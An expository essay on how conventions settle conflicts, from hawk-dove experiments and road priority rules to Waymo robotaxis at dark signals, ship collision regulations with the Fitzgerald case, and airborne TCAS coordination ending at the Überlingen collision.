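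Gintis argued in *The Endowment Effect and the Origin of Private Property* (2008) that the endowment effect probably has a genetic basis, because no plausible cultural norm encourages it and most of human evolution happened before any institution protected property. Evidence from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, counts against this. Apicella, Azevedo, Christakis and Fowler found no endowment effect among Hadza living in isolated areas, but found one among those more exposed to markets and modern society. The effect may therefore be partly a product of trade and property rather than their origin. The study doesn't show whether isolated Hadza respect possession, which they might do for other reasons.

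The endowment effect also can't explain all of Fabbri and colleagues' results. Players who had won only a colour fought more than their opponents, although they did not yet own anything they could lose, so winning a contest evidently helped to decide who would fight. The participants had also lived all their lives under laws and customs that protect owners, so they may have arrived already treating possession as a focal point. Fabbri and colleagues cite studies in which young children already defend what they hold and respect what others hold, but they say that their experiment can't separate upbringing from an innate tendency.

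*Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) models individuals who can respond to conflict by changing whom they interact with instead of how they behave. The model has two possible conventions, and this ability strongly favours the alternative to the owner-wins rule.

### Arbitrary labels and unequal gains

Permanent labels can leave the losing group worse off than having no convention, even if its members often meet each other. Suppose that reds and blues in the running example meet their own colour half the time, and that blues always yield to reds. Without the convention, everyone would average 12.5 per meeting. With it, reds average 31.25 and blues 6.25. The overall average rises to 18.75 because there are fewer fights.

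No single blue gains by refusing to yield, but blues could overturn the rule together, because reds would do better to yield if blues fought them more than half the time. Until enough blues join in, however, each blue who fights does worse than by yielding, and the others gain by waiting.

The losers may also stop seeing the rule as arbitrary. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis attribute this argument to Sugden, who developed it from David Hume. People are uncomfortable that an arbitrary rule can make so much difference to who gets what, so they look for a principle that would make it fair. People who yield to reds out of habit come to believe that reds deserve more. This belief would make the convention more stable, because a blue who broke it would face disapproval as well as a fight.

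The evidence for this is indirect. In Sydney, favoured players kept demanding more even after an equal and better outcome became available, which fits the idea that they felt entitled to it. But the players never said what they thought was fair. The disadvantaged could have yielded because they expected a fight, and they predicted their opponents' behaviour increasingly well as the conventions formed. The disadvantaged players' cooperation with one another also shows that they had given up on equal shares only with the other colour. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis describe their account as suggestive at best.

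Dislike of inequality can also influence which convention people choose. Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq (2023), in *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, gave players fixed red or blue roles for 15 rounds at a time and let them choose among 11 levels of aggression. When the two roles were equally strong, every equilibrium without randomizing gave one side 76 points and the other 24, and players did not separate clearly into hawks and doves. Another version made the reds stronger by raising their payoffs and lowering the blues' payoffs for every combination of choices. One set of equilibria gave the strong side 87 and the weak side 13, and another gave the strong side 35 and the weak side 65. Players coordinated more often than in the equal version, and they settled on the second, less unequal set, in which the weak side was aggressive and the strong side yielded.

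Fairness could explain this choice, but so could caution, because a strong player who yielded was guaranteed at least 35, compared with 24 for a yielding player in the equal version. Either way, a difference in strength helped players settle on a rule that favoured the weaker side.

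## Traffic lights and priority rules at road junctions

In the laboratory groups with permanent colours, the same people lost every time. Drivers mostly swap roles, waiting at one junction and going first at another, usually against a stranger, so the losses from following a rule largely even out.

The stakes also differ from those of the hawk-dove game. Going first saves a few seconds, while a crash can kill. Two doves share the prize, but two drivers who both hold back just lose time, because neither moves. Suppose that giving way delays a driver by 5 seconds, that both lose 8 seconds if both hold back, and that each would accept a delay of a million seconds, nearly 12 days, to avoid a crash. If they randomized independently, each would drive on only about eight times in a million. They would almost never crash, but they would lose 8 seconds at nearly every meeting. Under a rule that gives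 each driver priority half the time, each loses an average of 2.5 seconds. Real drivers also misjudge speeds and distances, so a rule prevents some crashes that this example leaves out.

Both drivers have reason to comply even without police enforcement. The driver who must give way does so because another car is about to cross in front, and the driver with priority goes because waiting would waste 8 seconds. This holds only if there is another car and its driver will go.

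### Three ways to break the tie

A traffic light is the usual example of a shared signal in Aumann's theory. It works like a public coin toss, since a driver who sees green can infer that the cross traffic has red. The signal doesn't depend on who deserves to go first, and over many journeys most drivers get their share of green. But the light stops drivers even when nobody is coming, and it needs electricity.

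Priority to the right needs no equipment. When two cars approach on crossing roads, exactly one of them has the other on its right and must give way. Priority to the left would work as well. The rule doesn't help two drivers who face each other, because neither is on the other's right. Traffic codes therefore add other rules. *Give way rules*, a Swedish driver-training page from ikorkort.nu, lists a separate one for turning.

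At a four-way stop, common in the United States, every driver must stop, and whoever arrived first goes first. If two cars arrive together, the one on the right has priority. Drivers must therefore agree on who arrived first, which is harder to check than a car's position or the color of a light. They can also hurry to arrive first, although having to stop limits what they gain.

Suppose four cars reach a crossing together, one from each side. The southern car has the eastern car on its right, the eastern car has the northern, the northern has the western, and the western has the southern. Each must give way to the car on its right, so if all four obey, nobody moves. Three cars can't get stuck like this. If no car comes from the west, the northern car has nobody on its right and goes first, followed by the eastern car and then the southern.

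If one car arrives before a second, and the second before a third, then the first also arrives before the third, so order of arrival can't create a circle in which each driver must yield to the next. At a four-way stop, that circle therefore arises only when all four drivers seem to arrive at once.

Waiting for ever isn't an equilibrium, because a driver who is sure that the other three will wait does best to go. But all four can reason this way, so they are playing chicken without a signal. Any difference that they all notice can settle the matter, such as a wave of the hand or one car creeping forward. They need to settle only who goes first, because the ordinary rule then gives the rest of the order. If the southern car goes first, the western car has nobody on its right and goes next, followed by the northern car and then the eastern one.

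### When custom overrides the law

Drivers obey priority to the right less often than they obey priority signs. In late 2011, an observer spent 30 hours at each of two small junctions in the Belgian province of Limburg. At both, a busy road crossed a road with about a ninth as much traffic. Drivers complied in 92 per cent of encounters where signs and road markings gave the busy road priority, and in 73 per cent where priority to the right applied.

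Most of the violations were by drivers on the busy road. The observer's counts imply that they went first in 46 of the 115 encounters where the driver from the quiet road had priority, while drivers from the quiet road went first in only 8 of the 86 where they should have given way. Drivers were treating the busy road as the main road, although legally it wasn't. This custom meets the obedience condition as well as the law does, because a driver on the quiet road who expects the other car to keep going is better off waiting. It also favours the same road every time, so people who live on the quiet road have to give way more often than they would under the law.

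At both junctions, drivers who should have given way were more likely to break the rule when they arrived first. At the junction with priority to the right, they were also more likely to break it when they kept up their speed, and less likely when they stopped.

Drivers on the busy road didn't look to either side in just over half of the encounters at that junction, and violations were more common when they didn't look. This may be because they were driving faster. But a driver who isn't looking can't respond to a challenge, so not looking affects other drivers much as a visible commitment to fight would.

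Poor compliance with the formal rule doesn't necessarily cause many more crashes. Combined results from 14 studies suggest that replacing priority to the right with signs that favour one road reduces injury crashes by about 3 per cent, though the true effect could be zero. Drivers go faster on a road with signed priority, which may offset the benefit of clearer rules. Custom may also coordinate drivers fairly well if they all know it.

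The danger comes when one driver relies on the law and the other on custom. Drivers do seem to differ in this way. When 1,276 Swedish drivers answered questions about ten imaginary crossings where priority to the right applied, one group said they rarely gave way and another said they always did. A third group said they mostly followed the rule, and a fourth group's answers depended on the junction.

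### Fear of a crash and fear of a fine

Cross traffic is enough to make most drivers stop at a red light at a busy crossing. When the crossing is empty, there is no contest to settle, because the driver has nobody to give way to. Suppose the wait is 30 seconds and a crash is again as bad as losing a million seconds. A driver then does better on average by running the light if the chance of a crash is below 3 in 100,000, and a driver who sees an empty road may well think it is.

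A fine can restore the reason to stop. A driver who values time at $20 an hour loses about 17 cents by waiting 30 seconds. A $100 fine outweighs that loss if the police catch more than one violation in 600.

Many drivers run red lights despite knowing the danger. Hu's *Red light running*, a summary from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that 81 per cent of drivers in a 2023 American survey called it very or extremely dangerous to drive through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped. Yet 27 per cent had done so in the past 30 days. Crashes involving red-light running killed 1,086 people in the United States in 2023, about half of them pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles.

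Fear of injury alone can't explain who obeys traffic lights. *Analysis of Traffic Crashes Caused by Motorcyclists Running Red Lights* cites research in Changsha, China, where the rate of running red lights was 0.14 per cent for motorists but between 18 and 19 per cent for motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. Pedestrians have the most to fear from a collision, but they can also see gaps in the traffic and stop at once, and they have no number plate for a camera to read.

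Cameras help separate the two motives because they raise the chance of a fine without changing the traffic on the other road. Hu reports that in Philadelphia, lengthening the yellow light by about a second cut violations by 36 per cent, and adding cameras cut the remaining violations by 96 per cent. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a year after ticketing began in Arlington, Virginia, violations at least half a second into the red were 39 per cent less likely than expected, and those at least a second and a half into the red were 86 per cent less likely.

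Late violations are more dangerous. The US Federal Highway Administration cites an estimate that the median crash of this kind happens about 9 seconds into the red. By then the queue on the other road has usually moved off, so the crossing may look empty until a car arrives at full speed.

Red light cameras reduce crashes less than they reduce violations. In *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020) combined results from 38 studies and found that cameras were associated with 20 per cent fewer injury crashes and 24 per cent fewer right-angle crashes. However, most of the studies used weak methods, and those that controlled better for other influences found no statistically significant fall in right-angle crashes. Consistent with the main result, the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes in 14 large American cities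 that removed their cameras was 30 per cent higher than Hu and a colleague would have expected with the cameras on.

Cohn and colleagues found 19 per cent more rear-end crashes with red-light cameras. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a fine may surprise the driver behind, who expected both cars to get through on yellow.

Some red-light runners may not be deterred by danger or fines. Hu notes that red-light runners in fatal crashes between vehicles were more likely than the other drivers to be drunk or speeding, and less likely to have a valid licence.

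### Waymo's cars at dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads, so drivers had to fall back on another convention. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, designs its driverless cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many of them came to a halt. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of the cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

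Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why the company's cars stopped at junctions during a larger power failure. A car at a traffic light that has lost power sometimes requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. This had worked in smaller power failures, but this time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. They could still have used the four-way rule to decide when to go, but they stopped because they needed outside confirmation before acting on it. As a result, junctions that had been separate contests all came to depend on one queue of requests.

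The streets were also unusually hard to interpret. A passenger who got out and walked told The Drive that many people were crossing because there were no lights, and that he thought the car didn't know what to do. A car that waits for every pedestrian can repeatedly lose its turn, even if every driver respects the order of arrival.

Waymo suspended its service, which resumed on Sunday evening (Fortune, 2025). Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on Saturday. It didn't publish how many of those signals they got stuck at, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society argued that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about this and other incidents.

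Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews. The first change addresses the cause most directly, because information that the whole district has lost power gives a car's software better grounds for predicting that other drivers will also treat the junction as a four-way stop.

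The change doesn't cover every situation in which a car may be unsure whether to proceed. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### Cars that always yield

Caution can also change how other people behave. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to study pedestrians and driverless cars at crossings. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver takes a risk, because the driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. According to a UC Santa Cruz summary, pedestrians can step out with impunity in front of a car designed to avoid all risk. City centres might become friendlier to people on foot, but driverless cars would be slow there and fewer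 people might want them.

As in the hawk-dove game, a driver does best by holding firm against a car that always yields, so nobody has a selfish reason to respect a rule that gives such a car priority.

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, studied this situation in a driving simulator. Fifty licensed drivers met a driverless car at a four-way junction, where the two arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, another never did, and a third imitated human drivers. The published counts show how often the human driver crossed first:

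| Behaviour of the driverless car | The car had priority | The human had priority | Priority was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yielded | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Imitated human drivers | 45% | 69% | 60% |
| Never yielded | 4% | 5% | 6% |

When the car imitated human drivers, having priority made a difference of 24 percentage points to how often the human went first. When the car always yielded, the difference was 9 points, which could easily be chance with about 75 trials behind each figure. The smaller difference doesn't prove that the drivers deliberately exploited the car, since going first is a sensible response to any car that has stopped to let you pass. The car that never yielded got through first about 95 per cent of the time, even when it didn't have priority.

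Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses Waymo's traffic recordings to compare 706 cases in which a human driver moved into the lane ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 in which one moved in ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human. The difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds.

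Drivers may take smaller gaps because they know the Waymo will make room, or because they correctly judge that it brakes reliably. Alhuraish and colleagues accept that both could be true. They see a sign of exploitation in the fact that drivers who cut in were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 4 km/h faster than a human-driven car. But a faster car is pulling away, so it can safely use a smaller gap. Gaps under 5 metres were also rarer ahead of a Waymo, at 9 per cent of cases compared with 14 per cent ahead of a human-driven car, which would be unexpected if drivers were exploiting the Waymo as much as they could.

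A self-driving car could discourage pedestrians from exploiting it by sometimes refusing to yield. Suppose a pedestrian would save 5 seconds by stepping out. If being hit would be as bad as losing a million seconds, a chance of about 1 in 200,000 that the car won't stop is enough to deter them. No company could openly program a car to run people over at even that rate. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, suggest that the threat of coming uncomfortably close could replace the threat of a collision.

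They tested the idea with 27 people, who each walked 20 times across the path of a real driverless vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take small steps. Every half second during a contest, a program chose at random between full speed and half speed, with probabilities taken from the equilibrium of a repeated game of chicken. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contested moments. That figure is weak evidence of how well the method works, because the experimenters moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close, and they didn't test a vehicle that always yielded.

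The pedestrians behaved as if a collision or near miss were only as bad as losing about 3 seconds. A vehicle would then have to refuse to yield more than five times in eight to deter someone who could save 5 seconds. The pedestrians had good reason not to be afraid, because an operator on board could stop the vehicle at any moment. The operator made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

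Waymo has already made its cars less deferential. SFist (2025) reported in June that they had begun to roll forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, wrote that a Waymo used to wait if another car reached a stop sign at the same time. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to run more of them in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Bindley's article appeared less than three weeks before the power failure, so the cars were already more assertive in ordinary traffic when they stalled because they were unsure of the situation.

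It is also unclear who would make more assertive cars obey the rules. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect traffic law, but in September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Bindley explained that they couldn't issue a ticket because California law didn't yet allow officers to cite a car without a driver, although that was about to change.

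## Give-way rules between ships

When two motor ships are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its starboard side (the right, facing forward) must keep out of the way. Cars follow much the same rule at a junction with priority to the right. The ship rule is one of the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which date from 1972 and took effect in 1977. *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, a handbook from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, contains them alongside the American rules for rivers and lakes.

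Two drivers who both give way only lose time, but two ships that both give way may collide. A large ship can't stop quickly, so its crew usually avoids a collision by turning, and if both ships turn, they may steer into each other. The COLREGs therefore give duties to the ship with priority as well as to the one that must keep clear.

### Which ship gives way

Rule 13 covers overtaking. A vessel coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind another's beam (the line straight out from its side) must keep clear until it is well past. Rule 14 covers motor vessels meeting head-on. Neither has priority, and both turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side (left to left). Under Rule 15, the crossing rule, the ship giving way must also avoid passing ahead of the other if it can.

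At night, each crew can tell from the other ship's lights which rule applies. A ship carries a green light on its starboard side and a red one on its port side, each visible from straight ahead to 22.5 degrees behind the beam. A white sternlight covers the rest of the circle. An overtaking crew sees only the sternlight. In a crossing, the crew that must give way sees red and the other crew sees green.

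The choice of starboard in the crossing and head-on rules is arbitrary, because the mirror-image rules would work as well. The rule that an overtaking ship must keep clear is less arbitrary. The overtaking ship is faster and has the other in view ahead, so it can usually choose how to pass, while the slower ship would have to dodge something behind it.

Rule 18 assigns the duty to give way almost entirely according to real differences between vessels. Motor vessels keep out of the way of sailing vessels, and both keep out of the way of vessels fishing with gear that limits their movement. All of these keep clear of a vessel that can't manoeuvre properly, for example because it has broken down or is laying cable. The duty therefore usually falls on the vessel that can give way most easily. But a sailing boat that overtakes a motor ship must still keep clear, because Rule 13 takes precedence.

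Real differences also override the arbitrary rules on some American waters. On the Great Lakes and certain rivers, a motor vessel travelling downstream with the current has priority over one heading upstream, because a ship carried along by the current is harder to stop.

Under Rule 13, an overtaking vessel must give way however the angle between the ships later changes, so its crew cannot escape the duty by changing that angle. A crew unsure whether it is overtaking must assume that it is. This assumption matters most when the faster ship approaches from behind on the other's starboard side, because the faster ship must give way if it is overtaking, but the slower one must if the ships are crossing. Near the dividing line between overtaking and crossing, both crews could therefore believe that they have to yield.

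### A crossing step by step

Suppose ship A is heading north and ship B is heading west, both at 15 knots (nautical miles an hour). Each is four nautical miles from the point where their courses cross, so they will collide in 16 minutes if neither acts. A's crew sees B 45 degrees to starboard. Four minutes later the distance between the ships has fallen from 5.7 to 4.2 nautical miles, but B is still in the same direction. Rule 7 treats a steady compass bearing like this as a sign that the ships may collide.

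A has B on its starboard side, so A must give way. Rule 16 requires early and substantial action, and Rule 8 requires a change large enough for the other crew to notice. A turns 30 degrees to starboard and passes behind B. The detour delays A by two or three minutes.

Rule 17 requires B to keep its course and speed. The following distances show that the result of A's turn depends on whether B complies. They don't account for the time a ship takes to turn or slow down.

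| What B does when A turns 30° to starboard | Closest distance between the ships |
|---|---|
| Keeps its course and speed | 1.1 miles |
| Halves its speed | 0.3 miles |
| Turns 30° to port | They collide |
| Turns 30° to starboard | 2.1 miles |

If B slows down, it will be closer to the place where A was going to pass behind it. If B turns to port, it cancels A's turn completely, and the ships collide in about nine minutes instead of twelve. Because B has a duty to keep its course and speed, A's crew can calculate a safe course. Keeping on is also in B's interest, since B loses no time and the ships pass safely. A's crew has reason to give way because it expects B to keep going, and a few minutes' delay is much better than a collision.

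B may act on its own as soon as it becomes apparent that A isn't taking appropriate action, and it must act once the ships are so close that A alone can't prevent a collision. Without this exception, B would have to hold its course into a collision whenever A's crew failed to notice B. A still has to keep clear throughout.

The exception also makes B less predictable at the most dangerous moment, because B's crew may decide that A isn't going to act just as A's crew finally does. Rule 17 reduces this risk by requiring B, if circumstances allow, not to turn to port for a ship on its port side. If both ships turn to starboard, the distance between them grows. But a frightened crew on A might turn to port, and if B then turned equally far to starboard, the turns would again cancel out.

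A's crew also has a reason not to wait for B to move. B is not required to act until A can no longer avoid a collision by itself, so if A's crew waits that long, its own ship's safety depends on B's reactions.

### The Fitzgerald and the ACX Crystal

At about half past one in the morning on 17 June 2017, the US Navy destroyer USS Fitzgerald and the container ship ACX Crystal collided off the coast of Japan. Visibility was good. Fitzgerald was heading roughly south at about 20 knots, and Crystal east-north-east at about 18.5. Fitzgerald had Crystal on its starboard side, so it had to give way. The following timeline comes mainly from the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Marine Accident Investigation Report* (2019):

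| Time | Fitzgerald | Crystal |
|---|---|---|
| 01:17 | The officer in charge did not notice Crystal's turn | Began a turn to port |
| 01:20 | Another officer saw the danger and suggested slowing, but the officer in charge kept the speed | Kept its course |
| 01:24 | Began turning 10° to starboard to follow its planned route | Kept its course |
| 01:25 | Kept its speed | The officer on watch saw a ship about 3 miles away and expected it to give way |
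| 01:27 | The officer in charge ordered a turn to starboard, cancelled it, then ordered a turn to port and more speed, which the crew did not carry out | The officer flashed a signal lamp and got no answer |
| 01:29 | A more senior crew member took the wheel to carry out the orders | Began turning to starboard |

The ships collided at 01:30:34. Seven of Fitzgerald's crew drowned when their sleeping quarters flooded, and three others were injured. Nobody on Crystal was hurt.

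Between 01:24 and 01:27, the bearing from one ship to the other changed by only 0.7 degrees while the distance fell from 3.9 to 2.2 miles, a warning that they might collide. But Fitzgerald's officer in charge was watching another container ship on a parallel course. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017), she at first confused Crystal with another vessel that would pass farther away. Fitzgerald's lookouts watched only the port side, although the ships it had to avoid were to starboard. The Navy also found that the crew was tired, the radar was badly adjusted and its officers did not know the COLREGs well enough.

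Crystal's officer at first kept his course, as Rule 17 required, but he was still keeping it more than a minute and a half after first flashing the lamp. The Japanese investigators noted that the lamp was not the prescribed warning, which is at least five short blasts on the whistle. Neither ship radioed the other. Crystal started turning only 81 seconds before the collision, too late for a ship of its size.

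Just before the collision, Fitzgerald was trying to turn to port while the other ship was turning to starboard, a combination that can cancel out. This probably made little difference, because Fitzgerald's turn had hardly begun. The Japanese tracks show it still on its old course seven seconds before the impact.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* puts the main blame on Fitzgerald, the ship that had to give way. It gives the probable cause as the bridge team's failure to take early and substantial action. The contributing causes it lists include poor communication on the destroyer, the Navy's weak oversight of training and fatigue, and the failure of Crystal's officer to detect the destroyer early or do enough once he was in doubt.

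Fitzgerald's officer in charge recognised too late that the two ships were on a collision course, while Crystal's officer kept relying on her to give way. Nothing in these findings suggests that Fitzgerald's officer was gambling on Crystal to yield.

### How often mariners give way

Accident investigations can't show how often mariners follow the crossing rule, because they leave out the encounters that end safely. In the summer of 2018, two nautical students took turns riding a small passenger ferry across the Husøysund, a narrow strait in Norway busy with pleasure boats. Other vessels were on crossing courses during 3,152 of the ferry's trips. The students recorded 279 incidents in which another vessel broke the rules or created a risk. In 165 of them, a boat broke the crossing rule by failing to give way when it had the ferry on its starboard side. That is roughly one in twenty of the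 3,265 vessels that approached from the ferry's port side.

There were no collisions, largely because the ferry's captains usually waited, slowed down or passed behind the other boat. In the 12 most serious incidents, they had to reverse the engine, swerve or sound the horn. The captains kept going or signalled their intentions in a third of these incidents, compared with a tenth of the mildest ones. The researchers defined the mildest incidents partly as those in which the ferry waited or passed behind, so this difference doesn't prove that insisting on priority caused the danger.

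Some incidents arose because both sides could claim priority. A Norwegian rule tells pleasure boats in narrow passages to keep out of the way of scheduled vessels as far as possible. The captains thought this gave the ferry priority even over boats on its starboard side, where the COLREGs would require the ferry to yield. Experts in maritime law told the researchers that the law was unclear on this point. As at the Belgian road junctions, each party could expect the other to wait.

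Many of the pleasure boaters may have had little training, since Norway requires a boating licence only of people born in 1980 or later. Professional crews seem to break the rules less often, though the evidence on crossings is thin. *AIS-based Collision Avoidance Behaviour Assessment* (2025), from the German research centre Fraunhofer CML, used position broadcasts to review one container ship's encounters in 2023. It classed 8 of 305 as non-compliant, 5 of them through the container ship's fault. For a second ship, it classed 5 of 120 as non-compliant, all through the other vessel's fault. Overall, about 3 per cent of the 425 encounters were non-compliant, but only 30 of the 425 were crossings.

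Harmless behaviour can also look like a violation in position data. *Ship behavior during encounters in ports and waterways based on AIS data* found that about 14 per cent of overtaking ships in a year of data from the port of Rotterdam took no evasive action. Some may already have been on course to pass at a safe distance.

### Ships without crews

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), these ships must be as safe as conventional ones. The code sets goals and lets designers choose how to meet them. It has applied to large cargo ships on international voyages since 1 July 2026 but will remain voluntary for at least two years, as Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global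 Code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports.

Under the code, the crew members who manage an autonomous ship, on board or ashore, should be able to supervise the system, check its decisions and override it, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that the master remains responsible even when not on board. An override helps only if somebody uses it in time. On Fitzgerald, one officer saw the danger ten minutes before the collision, but the officer in charge did not slow down.

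The COLREGs apply to every kind of watercraft used for transport. They require vessels to act "in ample time" and pass at a "safe distance", but give no numbers, so mariners must use their judgement. Hagen, Knutsen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of COLREG-relevant parameters from historical AIS-data*, looked for suitable numbers in several years of ship tracks off Norway. They kept only encounters in which the ship required to give way had done so, and measured how early it acted, how far it turned and how much room it left. The type of encounter and the amount of nearby land influenced crews' actions most, so a single fixed distance would be a poor guide for software.

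Programmers still have to turn the rules into definite conditions. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) sets time limits for a planner that learns by trial and error. Once a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter has lasted for a set time, the ship must make the required turn within a second set time, and the danger must be over within twice that second time. These conditions apply only when the autonomous ship has to give way.

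The software on a ship with priority must also decide when to stop relying on the other ship to give way. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) includes a test scenario in which another vessel approaches from the port side and should give way, but keeps its course and speed. The software must then avoid the collision itself, preferably without turning to port. It has to infer from the other vessel's movements that the vessel will not give way, whereas the automatic systems on two aircraft can agree on opposite manoeuvres.

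The Husøysund observations were preparation for replacing the ferry with a crewless one. The researchers suggested that small ferries there should mostly avoid asserting priority and give way to every vessel on their starboard side, although this would slow the service in heavy traffic. Waiting at the quay is safe because other boaters can easily predict what a moored ferry will do. In mid-channel, a ferry that slowed unexpectedly could get in the way of a boat already turning to pass behind it.

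## Right of way and automatic collision avoidance between aircraft

Pilots on crossing courses follow nearly the same rule as ships' crews. Under *Annex 2* (2024), the rules of the air issued by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, the aircraft that has the other on its right gives way, and the other keeps its heading and speed. Two aircraft that meet head-on both turn right. Differences in aircraft type override the crossing rule. Powered aircraft give way to airships, gliders and balloons, airships to gliders and balloons, and gliders to balloons, so the aircraft that can manoeuvre least usually has priority.

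When two aeroplanes approach an airfield to land, the lower one goes first. A pilot could exploit this by dropping below the other, so the annex forbids using the rule to cut in front of an aircraft on its final approach or to overtake it.

These rules work only if pilots see each other in time, and two jets can approach each other at 12 nautical miles a minute. Air traffic controllers therefore keep airliners apart. If the controllers fail, equipment on the two aircraft selects which one climbs and which one descends.

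### How TCAS chooses who climbs

This equipment is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), known internationally as ACAS. The United States has required it on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993, and European countries began requiring it in 2000. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes how TCAS works in *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011).

Each TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that also answer air traffic control radar. The delay before a reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and most replies include the altitude. TCAS offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

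The unit then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, it announces "traffic, traffic" when this time falls below 48 seconds and the altitudes are close. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. Below 35 seconds, the unit issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". For two aircraft closing at 710 knots, these times correspond to about 9.5 and 6.9 nautical miles.

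To choose between a climb and a descent, the unit calculates where each would put its own aircraft when the two aircraft are closest. It assumes that the pilot will respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. It normally chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. If that direction would cross the other aircraft's altitude, the unit chooses the opposite one, provided it gives enough separation, which at these heights is 600 feet.

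A unit that chooses a climb sends the other a message restricting it to a descent, and repeats the message every second while the advisory lasts. Each unit checks for such a message before choosing and, if it has received one, normally chooses the direction opposite to the sender's. In most encounters one unit detects the danger slightly before the other, so its choice determines which way each aircraft goes.

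Occasionally both units choose at the same moment and pick the same direction. The unit with the higher Mode S address, a number that identifies the aircraft's transponder, then reverses its choice. No two aircraft should have the same address, so this breaks the tie.

The address is an arbitrary asymmetry that the authorities fix when they register the aircraft. Maynard Smith and Parker could not give a real example of a difference with no effect at all on a contest, but the address comes very close. It doesn't affect how well an aircraft climbs or how much its crew would mind descending. A crew can't get a better address by hurrying or by making a false claim in the air.

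When two particular aircraft tie, the same one always has to reverse, much as players with permanent colours in Sydney always had the same role. But it loses nothing lasting. According to the FAA, an advisory should typically take an aircraft no more than 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude, and the crew then returns to that altitude. Neither crew has much reason to care which way its aircraft goes, so the choice is closer to pure coordination than to a hawk-dove contest.

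Both crews nevertheless have a strong reason to obey. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude with 35 seconds left, and one crew climbs exactly as TCAS expects. The vertical gap when they meet then depends on the other crew:

| What the other crew does | Approximate vertical gap |
|---|---|
| Descends as advised | 1,400 feet |
| Stays level | 700 feet |
| Climbs at the same rate | None |

Manoeuvring the wrong way is worse than doing nothing, as it is when two ships' turns cancel out. TCAS only recommends an action, as the coordinator of landing sites does in Im and colleagues' simulations. Under FAA guidance, pilots should disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves.

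### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 was flying west on its way from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany with working TCAS units, and Zurich air traffic control was handling both. The following timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator. Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

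| Time | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announced traffic | TCAS announced traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Kept its altitude | The controller began telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advised a descent, and the crew obeyed | TCAS advised a climb just as the crew began to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Continued descending | The controller repeated his instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advised a faster descent | Continued descending |
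| 21:35:19 | The crew reported a TCAS descent, but the controller didn't hear | Continued descending |
| 21:35:24 | Continued descending | TCAS advised a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | Collided at 34,890 feet | Collided at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died, 69 on the Tupolev and two on the Boeing.

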